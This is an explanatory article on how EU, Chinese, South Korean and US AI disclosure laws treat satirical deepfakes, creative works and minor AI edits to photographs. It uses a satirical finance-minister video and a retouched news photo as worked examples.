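# Exceptions for Satire, Art and Editing in AI Content Disclosure Laws

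## What do AI disclosure laws require, and who owes the label?

AI disclosure laws require companies, publishers or individuals to reveal that an AI system made or altered a piece of content. The European Union, China and South Korea have general rules, all of which took effect between September 2025 and August 2026. Several US states have narrower rules for election messages, advertisements or the companies that run AI generators. The EU's rule is Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, list the article's aims as reducing impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud.

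Some AI content, such as a film with a de-aged actor, a political joke or a family photo with the red eyes corrected, deceives nobody or would be worse with a label. Most disclosure laws therefore soften, remove or shift the labeling duty for creative works, satire, small edits or text that a person has reviewed.

Two invented cases show where that gets difficult. In the first, a satire account posts a realistic AI video of a serving finance minister announcing a tax on laughter. Regular followers get the joke, but someone who receives the clip from a cousin, without the account's name, may think the announcement is real. In the second, a newspaper publishes a news photograph of a real event after using AI to remove a passer-by and brighten the sky. To decide whether an exception applies in either case, we first need to know which kind of notice might be required and who would have to give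 it.

### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

A visible label is a notice people can see or hear without tools, such as a caption, a logo in the corner of a video or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect and people normally cannot. It may be stored in the file's metadata (descriptive data saved with the file) or in the content itself, as a watermark spread through the pixels or the sound.

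The EU assigns machine-readable marking and audience disclosure to different parties. Under *Article 50*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider of an AI system must ensure that its outputs carry a machine-readable mark. The deployer, who uses the system, must disclose certain outputs to the audience. The European Commission explains that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark alone, because viewers cannot perceive it.

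A voluntary Code of Practice from June 2026 sets out how to mark and label AI content. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Commission and the board of national AI regulators concluded that no single marking technique is yet effective, interoperable, robust and reliable all at once. Providers who sign the Code must therefore generally use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Deployers who sign can use a free EU icon built on the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a video should carry the label at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals, and a notice only in the end credits is too late.

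### The European Union: providers and deployers

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider's duty arises whenever a system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text. The deployer's duty is narrower, with two triggers. One is a deepfake, which the Act defines as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that looks or sounds like "existing" people, things, places, other beings or events, and that someone could wrongly take to be genuine or true. The other is AI-made or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. (Article 50 also covers chatbots and systems that read emotions or sort people by their bodies, which raise other questions.)

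The legal definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday meaning. The European Commission reads the word "existing" in that definition to include people and events that could plausibly exist, so a depiction of an invented politician can qualify. It also treats the test as objective, so content can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone.

A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, which the Commission takes to mean being responsible for deciding whether and how to use it. The deployer does not need technical control of the system. If a newspaper's picture editor uses an AI tool on the newspaper's instructions, the newspaper is the deployer and the editor has no separate duty to label. A company that commissions an advertisement but leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. The rule also covers deployers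 outside the Union if they foresee that their content will spread there, and the Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as one way of foreseeing this.

The largest gap in the deployer's duty is the Act's exclusion of people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's examples include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and sharing them on social media. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, does not count an activity as personal if it brings regular economic benefit or is part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. If a hobbyist and a working comedian posted the same satirical video of a finance minister, only the comedian would be a deployer, and viewers could not tell from the video which of them had made it. The provider of the generator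 would have to mark the file in both cases, because the exclusion covers only deployers.

The AI Act's disclosure duties also don't cover a social network that only hosts what others have made, because it is neither a provider nor a deployer. Under the Act, the Commission can only strongly encourage it to preserve marks and labels. Other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act, may require more.

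Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, under an amending law that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Deployers got no grace period. They need not label images, audio or video generated before 2 August, but for text, whether the rule applies depends on the publication date, so it covers an article that AI drafted in July and a website published in September.

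A provider or deployer who breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

### China: the whole chain

China's measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover more of the stages through which content is distributed. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the English translation in the AGORA database of AI laws, uses "explicit" for visible labels and "implicit" for machine-readable marks. The company that supplies the generator must put an implicit label in the file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. It must also add an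 explicit label if its service is of a type listed in earlier Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", such as generated faces, cloned voices and simulated scenes. If users can download the result, the downloaded file must carry the explicit label too.

Platforms have work to do here that the AI Act does not give them. A platform must check the metadata of what people upload, and its duty then follows the strength of the evidence:

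- Where the metadata contains a mark, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- Where there is no mark but the uploader declares AI use, it tells them that the content may be AI-generated.
- Where it finds neither, but detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it tells them that it suspects as much.

The measures also apply to ordinary users. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content through a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the European rules, the measures have no exclusion for personal use. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They set no fines of their own and leave sanctions to existing laws.

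### South Korea: only the companies that supply AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, binds "AI business operators". The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim explains that these are companies that develop and provide AI systems and companies that build products or services on those systems. Some English translations call the second group "deployers", a term that has a different meaning in EU law. Someone who uses AI to make their own content is a "user", and the Act does not bind users. Shin & Kim gives the example of a YouTuber who produces videos with OpenAI's generator Sora, and it generally places a film studio that uses AI effects in the same position.

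Article 31 of the Act gives operators three duties. They must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. They must label generated output as AI-generated. When output is hard to tell from reality, they must give a notice or label that users will clearly recognise. For ordinary output, operators can choose between a visible label and a machine-readable mark, but a mark must come with at least one notice in text or speech. Deepfakes must have a visible label. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) adds that operators may skip some or all of the notice and labelling where the use of AI is apparent or the AI serves only their internal business.

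South Korea's penalties are light compared with Europe's. Failing to give advance notice can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), while a missing label leads first to a corrective order. The science ministry has put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary.

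Companies have found the division of labour hard to follow. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that 212 of the 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk by late September 2026 concerned the transparency duties. One complaint was that the extra notice makes the invisible watermark pointless. A bill in the National Assembly would bring Korea's division of duties closer to Europe's. According to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, developers would add machine-readable marks, and the services built on their models would add labels that people can recognise.

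Neither the Act nor that split would require a social network to keep the label on a clip that is already circulating. The lawyer Park Ji-yeon, of the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this at a November 2026 seminar, according to 홍 (2026), *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야*. Park wants a separate law for platforms. The ministry has scheduled a December hearing on its own reforms to the Act.

### The United States: a patchwork

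The United States has no general federal labelling law, and the states have mostly addressed one kind of harm at a time. Election laws are the most common. Washington State's 2023 law lets candidates sue the sponsor of an election advertisement that contains a synthetic depiction of them, but the sponsor has a defence if the advertisement discloses the manipulation. Other states' election laws apply only during a fixed number of days before a vote. A New York law in force since June 2026 requires anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose any AI-generated human performer they know it contains.

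California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to the European provider duty. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a machine-readable mark in images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label. An amendment of October 2025 moved its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply, and added duties for large platforms from 2027. A satirist in the United States may owe a label only in some states, at certain times and for certain subjects.

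### Five ways to let content off

Legislators have found five ways of sparing content the ordinary label:

- They can leave it outside the definition, as the EU's AI Act does with an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which the Commission considers too unrealistic to be a deepfake.
- They can exempt it fully, as Article 50 does with AI-written text on matters of public interest if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.
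- A lighter label keeps the disclosure but lets the maker place it where it does not spoil the work, which is the rule for evidently satirical or artistic deepfakes in Article 50 and, in similar terms, for artistic and creative works in Korea's Article 31.
- A conditional exception spares the content only if it carries a prescribed disclaimer, as California's election law AB 2839 did with satire before a federal court struck it down.
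- The law can pass the duty to the user, as China's measures do when a service supplies a copy without a visible label to someone who has asked for one and whose user agreement spells out the duty to label.

Each exception applies to a particular duty, so content that escapes one duty may still be subject to another. The European rule for satire relaxes only the deployer's duty to label. The provider's duty to add a machine-readable mark has no exception for satire or art. It does not apply to standard editing (preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new or materially changing its meaning, style or intent), to systems that do not substantially alter what the user put in, or to some uses in criminal investigations. The video of the finance minister should therefore carry a mark in its file even if it is satire. For the news photograph, the company behind the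 editing tool must determine whether the tool did more than standard editing, and the newspaper must separately determine whether the finished picture is a deepfake.

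## When does the EU allow a lighter label for art and satire?

The first subparagraph of Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act allows a lighter label when a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Deepfakes outside such works need the ordinary label, and content that is not a deepfake needs no label under this rule.

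The Act defines a deepfake but not "satirical", "artistic" or "evidently", so most of the detail comes from the Commission Guidelines. The Commission approved their content in July 2026. Under the covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready. By 5 November, the Commission's website offered them as adopted, in English and 22 other languages. In the July text, points 113 to 116 interpret the definition of a deepfake, and points 119 to 124 deal with creative works. National authorities can follow that interpretation when they enforce the rule, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

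### Is the content a deepfake?

The Commission splits the Act's definition of a deepfake into four tests. The content must resemble its subject, the subject must be "existing", the subject must be of a kind the definition lists, and the content must falsely appear "authentic or truthful". Content that fails any of these tests is not a deepfake.

According to the European Commission, resemblance means a high level of similarity, not necessarily an exact copy. The deployer judges this by how far the content reproduces its subject's distinctive features. The possible subjects are defined broadly. "Entities" covers animals and other living things, "events" covers any realistic scene, and a "person" can be a cloned voice or a synthetic avatar as well as a recognisable face.

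The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the test excludes only unrealistic subjects with no potential to mislead, such as dragons, people flying without machines or elephants driving cars.

Eight European associations of broadcasters and advertising sellers objected to that reading while the Guidelines were still a draft. They included ACT, which represents commercial television, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the alliance of public broadcasters. ACT's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), dated 17 June 2026 and addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, argued that the Commission had replaced "existing" with "realistic", contrary to the text and intent of the Act. It asked the Commission to cover only content with an actual risk of deception.

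The broadcasters have the stronger argument on the wording, since the legislators could have written "realistic" and did not. The Commission relies on the rule's purpose of reducing deception, and an invented witness to an invented explosion can misinform people just as a cloned politician can. The final text changed little on this point. The Commission's May draft referred to subjects that "can exist or could have existed", and the Commission later added "plausibly". The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *Always read the label* that the tech industry's hopes for a narrower concept had not been met. That is true of "existing", but the Commission did make concessions on when content falsely appears authentic.

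#### Authentic or truthful

The European Commission treats authenticity and truthfulness separately. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or making, for example a recording of a real person who really spoke. It is truthful if what it represents is factually correct. Because the definition of a deepfake uses the phrase "authentic or truthful", content can be a deepfake without containing a false statement. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulates the staff on the year's results. The video is a deepfake even if the results are correct, because the chief executive never recorded the message.

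Whether content counts as a deepfake depends partly on its setting, but not on its maker's intentions. In the final Guidelines, the Commission added that content may fall outside the definition if its intended and reasonably foreseeable audience does not expect it to be authentic or truthful. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake but is not decisive.

This addition matters most for film. AI-made background scenes, special effects and technical processing usually do not count as deepfakes if they are part of standard film production, so a film in which real actors ride across an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake. A film usually contains a deepfake if it has fully AI-generated actors, digital replicas of living or dead actors, de-aged faces or simulated performances. Viewers know that the story is made up, but they still assume that somebody performed it, and a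 synthetic actor makes that assumption false.

The Commission does not treat an AI voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, game or animation as a deepfake if nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Documentaries have less latitude because their audience expects the people, places and events on screen to be real. The Commission still accepts an AI-altered background that shows how far glaciers have retreated while a presenter walks through the mountains and explains the retreat.

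#### Whose eyes count

The Act uses an average person as the standard for whether people can tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, but the Commission rejects that standard for deepfakes. A deployer must consider everyone in the reasonably foreseeable audience, including children, older people and people with little experience of AI, and it may be enough that the content would mislead those groups.

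The broadcasters complained that this bases the standard on the most easily misled viewer. The Commission kept its standard, but under the final text deployers need not consider people whom the content reaches only because third parties spread it further than the deployer could reasonably foresee. For example, someone who shows a deepfake only in the subscriber section of a website does not have to assume that the general public will see it. The ACT letter also asked for an exclusion for minor changes to content as well as technical ones, and the final Guidelines extend the allowance for trivial edits to "insignificant substantive" changes.

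Under these rules, where satire is published can affect whether it counts as a deepfake. A deadpan fake interview in a members-only newsletter known for jokes may not be one. If the publisher puts the same interview on an open video platform, it may count as a deepfake, because the foreseeable audience includes people who have never heard of the newsletter.

### Does it evidently belong to a creative work?

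A deepfake qualifies for the lighter label if it forms part of at least one of five kinds of work. The European Commission interprets them as follows:

- Artistic works are made for the purpose of art, and include music, film and visual art.
- Creative works involve creative choices. A work that mainly follows functional or technical needs does not count.
- Satirical works aim to criticise society, politics, business or public figures by means of humour, such as irony, mockery or pastiche.
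- Fictional works are cultural works with an imaginary but lifelike setting.
- Analogous works have core traits in common with the other four without fitting neatly into any of them.

A "programme" is an individual item in a broadcaster's schedule or catalogue. Whether copyright protects the work is irrelevant.

These categories are broad. Almost every video involves creative choices, and a fraudster could call a fake bank advertisement fiction. The word "evidently" narrows them, because the lighter label is available only if the work's artistic or satirical nature is clear to its audience. If viewers could be unsure what they are looking at, the deployer must use the ordinary label, even if the maker sincerely intended satire.

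The Commission gives deployers three factors for judging this. The first is whether the content has the formats or styles of its category, such as exaggeration in satire or a recognisable visual style in art. The second is where it appears, since a platform or venue that people associate with comedy or fiction helps make its nature clear. The third is what the audience expects, for example in a cinema or a video game. The Commission does not rank the factors or say how many a work needs.

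The Commission justifies the lighter regime by freedom of expression and freedom of the arts and sciences, but reads its categories strictly because some risk of deception remains. ACT's *AI Principles for Broadcasters* (2026), which sets out commercial broadcasters' position, calls mandatory labelling a "blanket" measure and argues that any restriction must be proportionate to its interference with editorial and artistic freedom. If the categories are strict, producers of ambiguous work, including a good deal of serious art, must use the more intrusive notice.

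#### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's examples of works that qualify include films and trailers with de-aged actors or digital replicas of dead actors, if they are available in a cinema or on a streaming service. They also include AI-generated music in the individual style of existing artists, and game imagery that simulates real people. The Commission's example of satire is a manipulated image of an existing politician in a scene clearly meant to humorously criticise policy decisions the politician took or supported. The May draft of this example did not mention humour. Under the new wording, a deepfake of a politician that is hostile but not humorous is not satire, though it might still qualify as art or fiction.

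The examples that do not qualify for the lighter label include a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it. Another is a video in which a synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product and discusses only its functions. An image implying that celebrities took part in activities that never happened also does not qualify if it has no fictional, satirical or similar purpose.

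The remaining example is an AI-generated video of realistic Holocaust scenes on publicly available social media. The Commission gives no explanation, but the video probably does not qualify because of where it appears. In an open feed, viewers could mistake the scenes for historical footage, with no surrounding context to correct them. The same scenes in a feature film at a cinema would presumably qualify, since the Commission specifies a cinema or streaming service in its film example.

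### When satire also informs

In the final Guidelines, the European Commission added a rule that is awkward for satirists. If a deepfake is, for example, both informative and creative, its informative character "should always prevail" and the deployer must use the ordinary label. The Commission's May draft had no such rule, and even included an example, later deleted, in which a work with a secondary informative or commercial purpose could count as "analogous".

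Another change loosened the rule. The draft denied the lighter label to content with a "primarily" informative or commercial purpose, and the final text denies it only to content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial. For informative content, the two changes conflict, because if any informative character prevails over a creative one, it makes no difference whether the content is exclusively or only partly informative. The Commission also still says that a documentary with deepfakes might be evidently creative in some situations, which is hard to reconcile with "always". The looser wording mostly helps advertisers, whose funny or story-like advertisements can now qualify in some cases.

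Very little satire would qualify for a lighter label if the rule that information prevails were read literally. Satire criticises politics, business and public figures, and it can hardly do that without telling the audience something about them. In its comments on AI-written text, the Commission takes "informing the public" to include communicating opinions as well as facts, and satire expresses opinions. If "informing" had the same meaning here, most satirical deepfakes would lose the treatment that the Act expressly gives them. The guidelines are not binding, so they cannot remove a category that the legislators put into the law.

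"Informative" should probably be read more narrowly, to mean content that the audience would take as a factual account of real events. The Commission's example of informative content is news reporting, and it counts a humorous image of a politician as satire even though the image criticises real policy decisions. On this reading, a sketch about an invented tax is still satire. But if a deepfake minister on a comedy news programme read out next year's real income-tax rates between the jokes, viewers would be getting actual news, and the producers should use the ordinary label for at least that part.

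A newspaper that edited a passer-by out of a news photograph could not claim the lighter label, because a news photograph is meant to inform. If the edited picture is a deepfake, it needs the ordinary label.

### What must the lighter label look like?

The details are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, European Audiovisual Observatory). The Commission and the AI Board of national representatives have since assessed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content*.

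Signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, but regulators will focus on whether signatories kept their commitments, and may count that in their favour when setting a fine. The European Commission expects a deployer who has not signed to explain its own method, for instance by comparing it with the Code. The Code is therefore the safest guide even for a satirist who has not signed it.

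The experts who chaired the drafting, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out the ordinary label in Commitment 1 of the part for deployers and the lighter one in Commitment 3. The two have the same design. What changes is mainly the placement:

| | Ordinary label | Lighter label |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The letters "AI" as the main element, in the EU icon or an equivalent | The same |
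| Place online | On the content, or in an overlay that appears to be on it | Can be beside the picture, video frame or audio player |
| Place offline | On the content | Can be at the point of entry or sale, for example on a ticket, leaflet or package |
| Latest moment | First exposure | First exposure |
| Repetition in a video | After interruptions, and at regular intervals where possible | None prescribed, but the label must stay long enough for people to notice it easily |
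| Effort for the audience | None | None |

A gallery can print the notice in its exhibition leaflet, and a streaming service can show the icon next to the film. The icon can be small and give more information when clicked, as long as people can see it without doing anything. A notice that viewers can reach only by opening a menu or the terms of use would not meet the Act's requirement that the information be "clear and distinguishable".

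#### End credits

Film producers would probably like to disclose AI in the end credits, where audiences already find the names of the visual-effects companies. The Code is confusing on this point. Bontcheva and colleagues require the notice no later than first exposure to the content containing the deepfake, but their examples of how to provide it include "beginning/ end credits", and viewers have normally seen the deepfake before the end credits.

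The second draft of the Code, published in March as the European Commission's *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026), was clearer, allowing end credits only as a complement to an earlier notice. The deadline comes from Article 50(5) of the Act, so a voluntary code cannot relax it, and the European Commission says that deployers of creative works must meet it in any case. A producer should therefore put the notice in the opening credits or on the film's page before playback, and treat the end credits as an extra.

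The final Code is looser than the March draft in other ways. For live video, the draft called for a disclosure lasting at least five seconds in a top or bottom corner of the screen, while the final version only calls for one that lasts long enough to be noticed. The draft allowed a notice beside the frame only if the on-screen options were unavailable or would affect enjoyment of the work, and the final version drops that condition. The draft also said that the disclosure should travel with the content where feasible, while the final version only encourages signatories to work with platforms and distributors to preserve it.

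#### One notice or many?

Broadcasters also objected in the ACT letter that the draft Guidelines would in effect require a permanent label, although Article 50(5) sets only a latest time for disclosure. They argued that too many labels on harmless programmes would cause "banner blindness" and make viewers suspicious of trustworthy media. They gave no data, but noted that the Commission's own draft had acknowledged the risk. Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer for the public broadcasters, made a similar argument in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026): "If warning messages become ubiquitous, people will stop noticing them."

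The final text partly accommodates the broadcasters. The European Commission accepts a notice at the beginning, unless it is reasonably foreseeable that some people will miss the beginning. In that case the deployer should add later notices where possible, and may take account of the special rules for creative works. For a film in a cinema, one notice before the film should be enough. This is less certain for a satirical show on live television, which many viewers will switch on halfway through. Commitment 3 does not require repeated notices, but a producer who therefore shows only one may leave those viewers uninformed.

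A label does not make a deepfake lawful. The Commission states explicitly that satirists and artists who use the lighter labelling rules must still respect data protection, copyright and people's rights over their own image and voice.

### The minister's tax on laughter

If a working comedian made the video of the finance minister and posted it on a public satire account, it would very likely be a deepfake. It shows a recognisable minister in a realistic setting, and ministers do announce taxes. The absurdity of the tax weighs somewhat against this, because the European Commission considers the content's message as part of the whole. But a tax on laughter is physically possible, and a child, or an adult who has seen stranger news, could believe it. Both belong to the foreseeable audience of a public account. If the comedian had shown the video only to paying subscribers, who expect jokes,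 it might not be a deepfake, even if one of them later leaked it.

The video's purpose is satirical, so the harder question is whether viewers can tell. The account's name and its followers' expectations help, but much depends on the style of the clip. In one version, the minister reads out separate rates for giggles and belly laughs while an inspector fines a snorting reporter. The exaggeration is visible in the clip itself, so the comedian can probably use the lighter label. In a second version, the minister speaks soberly for thirty seconds in front of a flag, and only the account's name shows that it is a joke. Someone who sees that version in a feed may well be unsure, so it should have the ordinary label.

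It is unclear how much the comedian must consider viewers who are forwarded the clip without the account's name. The Commission lets deployers disregard reposting beyond the foreseeable audience when they decide whether something is a deepfake, but it does not repeat that allowance for the "evidently" test, which depends on the people "exposed" to the content. Forwarding is also easy to foresee on a platform with a share button. A cautious comedian would assume that some viewers will see the clip by itself.

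The ordinary label puts the "AI" icon on the picture itself, while the lighter one allows the icon beside the frame. If the clip is on a very large platform whose labelling tool gives clear notice of AI use, the comedian can rely on that tool there.

An icon on the picture and a notice beside the frame differ little to someone who watches on the platform. If a viewer downloads the file and sends it on, however, the icon goes with it and the notice is lost. Bontcheva and colleagues asked for repeated labels in ordinary deepfake videos because of such later uses, giving screenshots and clipped fragments as examples. A satirist who qualifies for the lighter label may still put the icon on the picture. For a realistic video of a serving minister, this would also remove most of the legal doubt about whether the joke was evident enough.

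## When is an edit too small to need a label?

The minister's video is entirely artificial, but AI changed only a few parts of the news photograph. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate tests for whether such a change needs a machine-readable mark and whether it needs a visible label, so a picture can need one without the other.

### Two exceptions for edited content

Article 50(2) has three exceptions to the provider's duty to add a machine-readable mark. One covers some uses in criminal investigations. The other two apply where the AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not substantially alter the input data or its meaning. The Act defines neither standard editing nor substantial alteration. A study of text marking that the European Commission (2026) released in May notes that the Act does not define an assistive purpose either, and suggests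 it could mean correcting the grammar of a human-written text.

The European Commission's July guidelines limit standard editing to preparatory work on existing content, such as correcting errors or adapting the layout, that leaves its meaning, style and intent materially unchanged. To decide whether an alteration is substantial, the provider has to compare the system's input with its output. Relevant factors include the format, the type of media, the style and any change in what the content conveys.

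The two exceptions overlap. The Commission gives a single list of examples for both and, as Orrick observes, does not explain which exception covers which example. This seldom matters, because either one is enough to exempt an edit from labeling.

The exceptions apply to each output separately. If a chatbot corrects the spelling in one letter and then drafts another, the provider has to mark only the draft. The duty can apply even when a person made most of a piece, because the Commission also treats content that mixes human and AI material as synthetic. The duty does not cover source code or very short outputs, such as single words and image captions.

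The Commission's main examples are these:

| | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, formatting, translation | Summaries; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Pictures | Minor cropping; small changes to light, colour and contrast; removing dust spots or red eye; blurring faces; deleting or obscuring a background; turning black and white into colour; filling in edges | Removing, replacing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning; swapping faces; altering body shape or skin colour; extreme changes of light or colour that change the message |
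| Sound and video | Noise reduction, compression, rescaling, limited stabilisation, small changes of playback speed | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice; realistic video of events that never happened |

Summaries of the Commission's list are not always reliable. The list exempts translation, face blurring and black-and-white conversion, but one row of Orrick's table marks all three as not exempt. Another row marks face blurring and black-and-white conversion as exempt.

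Some of the exempt edits add things that were not in the original. Colouring an old photograph adds estimated colours, extending a picture beyond its frame adds invented scenery, and translation replaces every word. The Commission seems to care less about how much material is new than about whether the content still conveys the same thing. The same reasoning explains an exemption for customised AI voices that help people with disabilities communicate, even though imitating a specific person's voice normally calls for a mark.

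It is harder to tell whether a change of style needs a mark. Under the Commission's definition, an edit that materially changes style goes beyond standard editing. But its examples exempt "minor stylistic polishing", and the rewriting that needs a mark changes style, structure "and" meaning. A scientist who uses AI to turn awkward English into fluent prose may change the style a good deal and the meaning hardly at all. A provider could use the Guidelines to argue either that this edit needs a mark or that it doesn't.

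### A separate threshold for the visible label

The newspaper must add a visible label only if the edited picture is a deepfake, regardless of these exceptions. The European Commission accepts that changes to "insignificant substantive or technical aspects" of existing content might not produce a deepfake. Its examples include removing a passer-by, adjusting the light, correcting colour and reducing noise. Whether an edit counts as insignificant depends on the context and on how it affects people's perception.

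The Commission gives advertisers more room than journalists. It expects extending the background of a product advertisement, or replacing it for clearly aesthetic reasons, to have only a minor effect on whether people find the advertisement authentic and truthful. The advertiser must not make the product itself look different or better than it is. For journalistic images, the Commission warns that substantial AI editing of background details may affect people's perception if it goes beyond "standard technical, editorial practices". It does not explain the difference, but its rule on audience expectations gives a reason: people expect a flattering backdrop in a car advertisement, but expect a news photograph to show what was there.

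When an AI tool redraws a news photograph as a cartoon, it changes the photograph's style, so the output probably needs a mark, though probably not a label, because few people would take the cartoon for a photograph. If a newspaper uses AI to delete the background of a picture, the tool's provider may not have marked the file, because deleting backgrounds is on the exempt list. The newspaper would still have to label the picture if the missing background misled readers about the event.

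### One photograph, several answers

Suppose the news photograph shows firefighters outside a burnt factory. The passer-by is a man walking his dog at the edge of the frame, and the newspaper brightened the sky slightly before publishing the picture on its website.

Brightening the sky needs no mark, because lightening is on the exempt list. Removing the dog-walker probably needs none either, since the Commission requires a mark for removing people only where that changes the meaning and substance of the picture. The newspaper probably doesn't have to add a visible label, because removing one man at the edge is hardly a substantial edit. The words "editorial practices" leave some doubt, though. The Associated Press, for example, has long forbidden its photographers to add or remove any element of a news picture, and a regulator that took such rules as the standard practice of journalism could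 decide that even this removal goes beyond it.

#### Who the passer-by is

Now suppose the man is the factory's owner, who has told reporters that he was abroad on the day of the fire. The tool removes the same number of pixels in response to the same instruction, but this time it removes evidence that he was lying, so the picture needs both a mark and a label.

Removing a man from a photograph can affect whether the edit needs a label, even if he is unimportant. If the accompanying article reports that the police had cleared the street, removing any stranger makes the photograph support a claim it would otherwise contradict.

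#### Where the picture appears

If the man is an ordinary dog-walker again and the picture appears in an advertisement for fire-resistant doors, the case for a visible label is weaker still, because viewers don't expect an advertisement to record who was in the street. The edit would cause problems for the advertiser only if it misrepresented the doors, for example by hiding that one had burned.

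If the photographer posts the edited picture on a private family account, the AI Act does not require a visible label, whoever the passer-by is, because the photographer is not a deployer. The tool's provider has the same duty to mark as before, and it cannot know which of these uses the photographer intends.

#### How much the sky changes

The original edit makes the sky a little brighter. If the newspaper instead turns a grey, smoky sky blue, readers may conclude that the fire was small or already out. That is close to the Commission's example of an extreme change in light or colour that alters the message, so the picture needs a mark and very probably a label.

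Even a slight increase in brightness might erase the smoke if it was faint. How much an edit changes the pixels is therefore a poor guide to its legal importance. Replacing the whole sky with a sunset from another photograph would alter many more pixels, but it could pass as an aesthetic choice in an advertisement. In a news picture, it would be a substantial edit to the background.

### Minor edits outside the EU

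China has no express exception for minor edits, and its threshold for visible labels depends on the type of service. 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), the labelling measures that China's internet regulator issued with three other authorities, defines the content it covers as information "generated" or "synthesised" with AI technology. The definition has no minimum amount of AI involvement.

The measures require a visible label if the service falls under Article 17 of the regulator's earlier rules on deep synthesis, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). Article 17 applies where the public could be confused or misled. It covers editing that significantly changes a person's identifying features and, more generally, services that can generate or "significantly change" information. A tool that only brightens skies probably falls outside Article 17, but one that can erase people is probably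 covered, and its provider might then have to label even a picture from which the tool removed only a dog-walker.

Article 16 of the 2022 rules sets no minimum edit size for hidden marks. Providers must add them to content people have "generated or edited" with the service. A newspaper that posts a picture on a platform must declare it if it is AI-generated, but the measures do not make clear whether a lightly retouched photograph counts.

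South Korea's AI Basic Act has no express exception for minor edits either. Its labelling duties cover output that generative AI has "generated", with a stricter duty for "virtual" sounds, images and videos that are hard to tell from reality. A provider could argue that a real photograph with one person removed is not virtual. The newspaper would have no labelling duty, because the Act does not bind mere users of AI.

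Where the picture goes also matters for the company that supplies the editing tool. According to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, the science ministry's guidelines allow flexible labelling inside a service but require clear marking once the content leaves it. If the retouched photograph counts as generated, an editing app could show a notice on its own screen while the user works, but would have to mark the exported file.

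American states often set the threshold in the definition of what they regulate. Washington's election law covers a manipulated recording of a person only if it gives a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of their appearance, speech or conduct than the original would. Brightening the sky behind a rival candidate would not meet that definition, but erasing the person whose hand the candidate was shaking might.

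California's AB 2839, an election law that a federal court struck down, had the most explicit clause on minor edits. It excluded media with only "minor modifications that do not significantly change the perceived contents or meaning", such as changes to brightness or contrast and the removal of background noise. These examples covered brightening a sky, but removing a passer-by would have been judged by the general test of contents and meaning.

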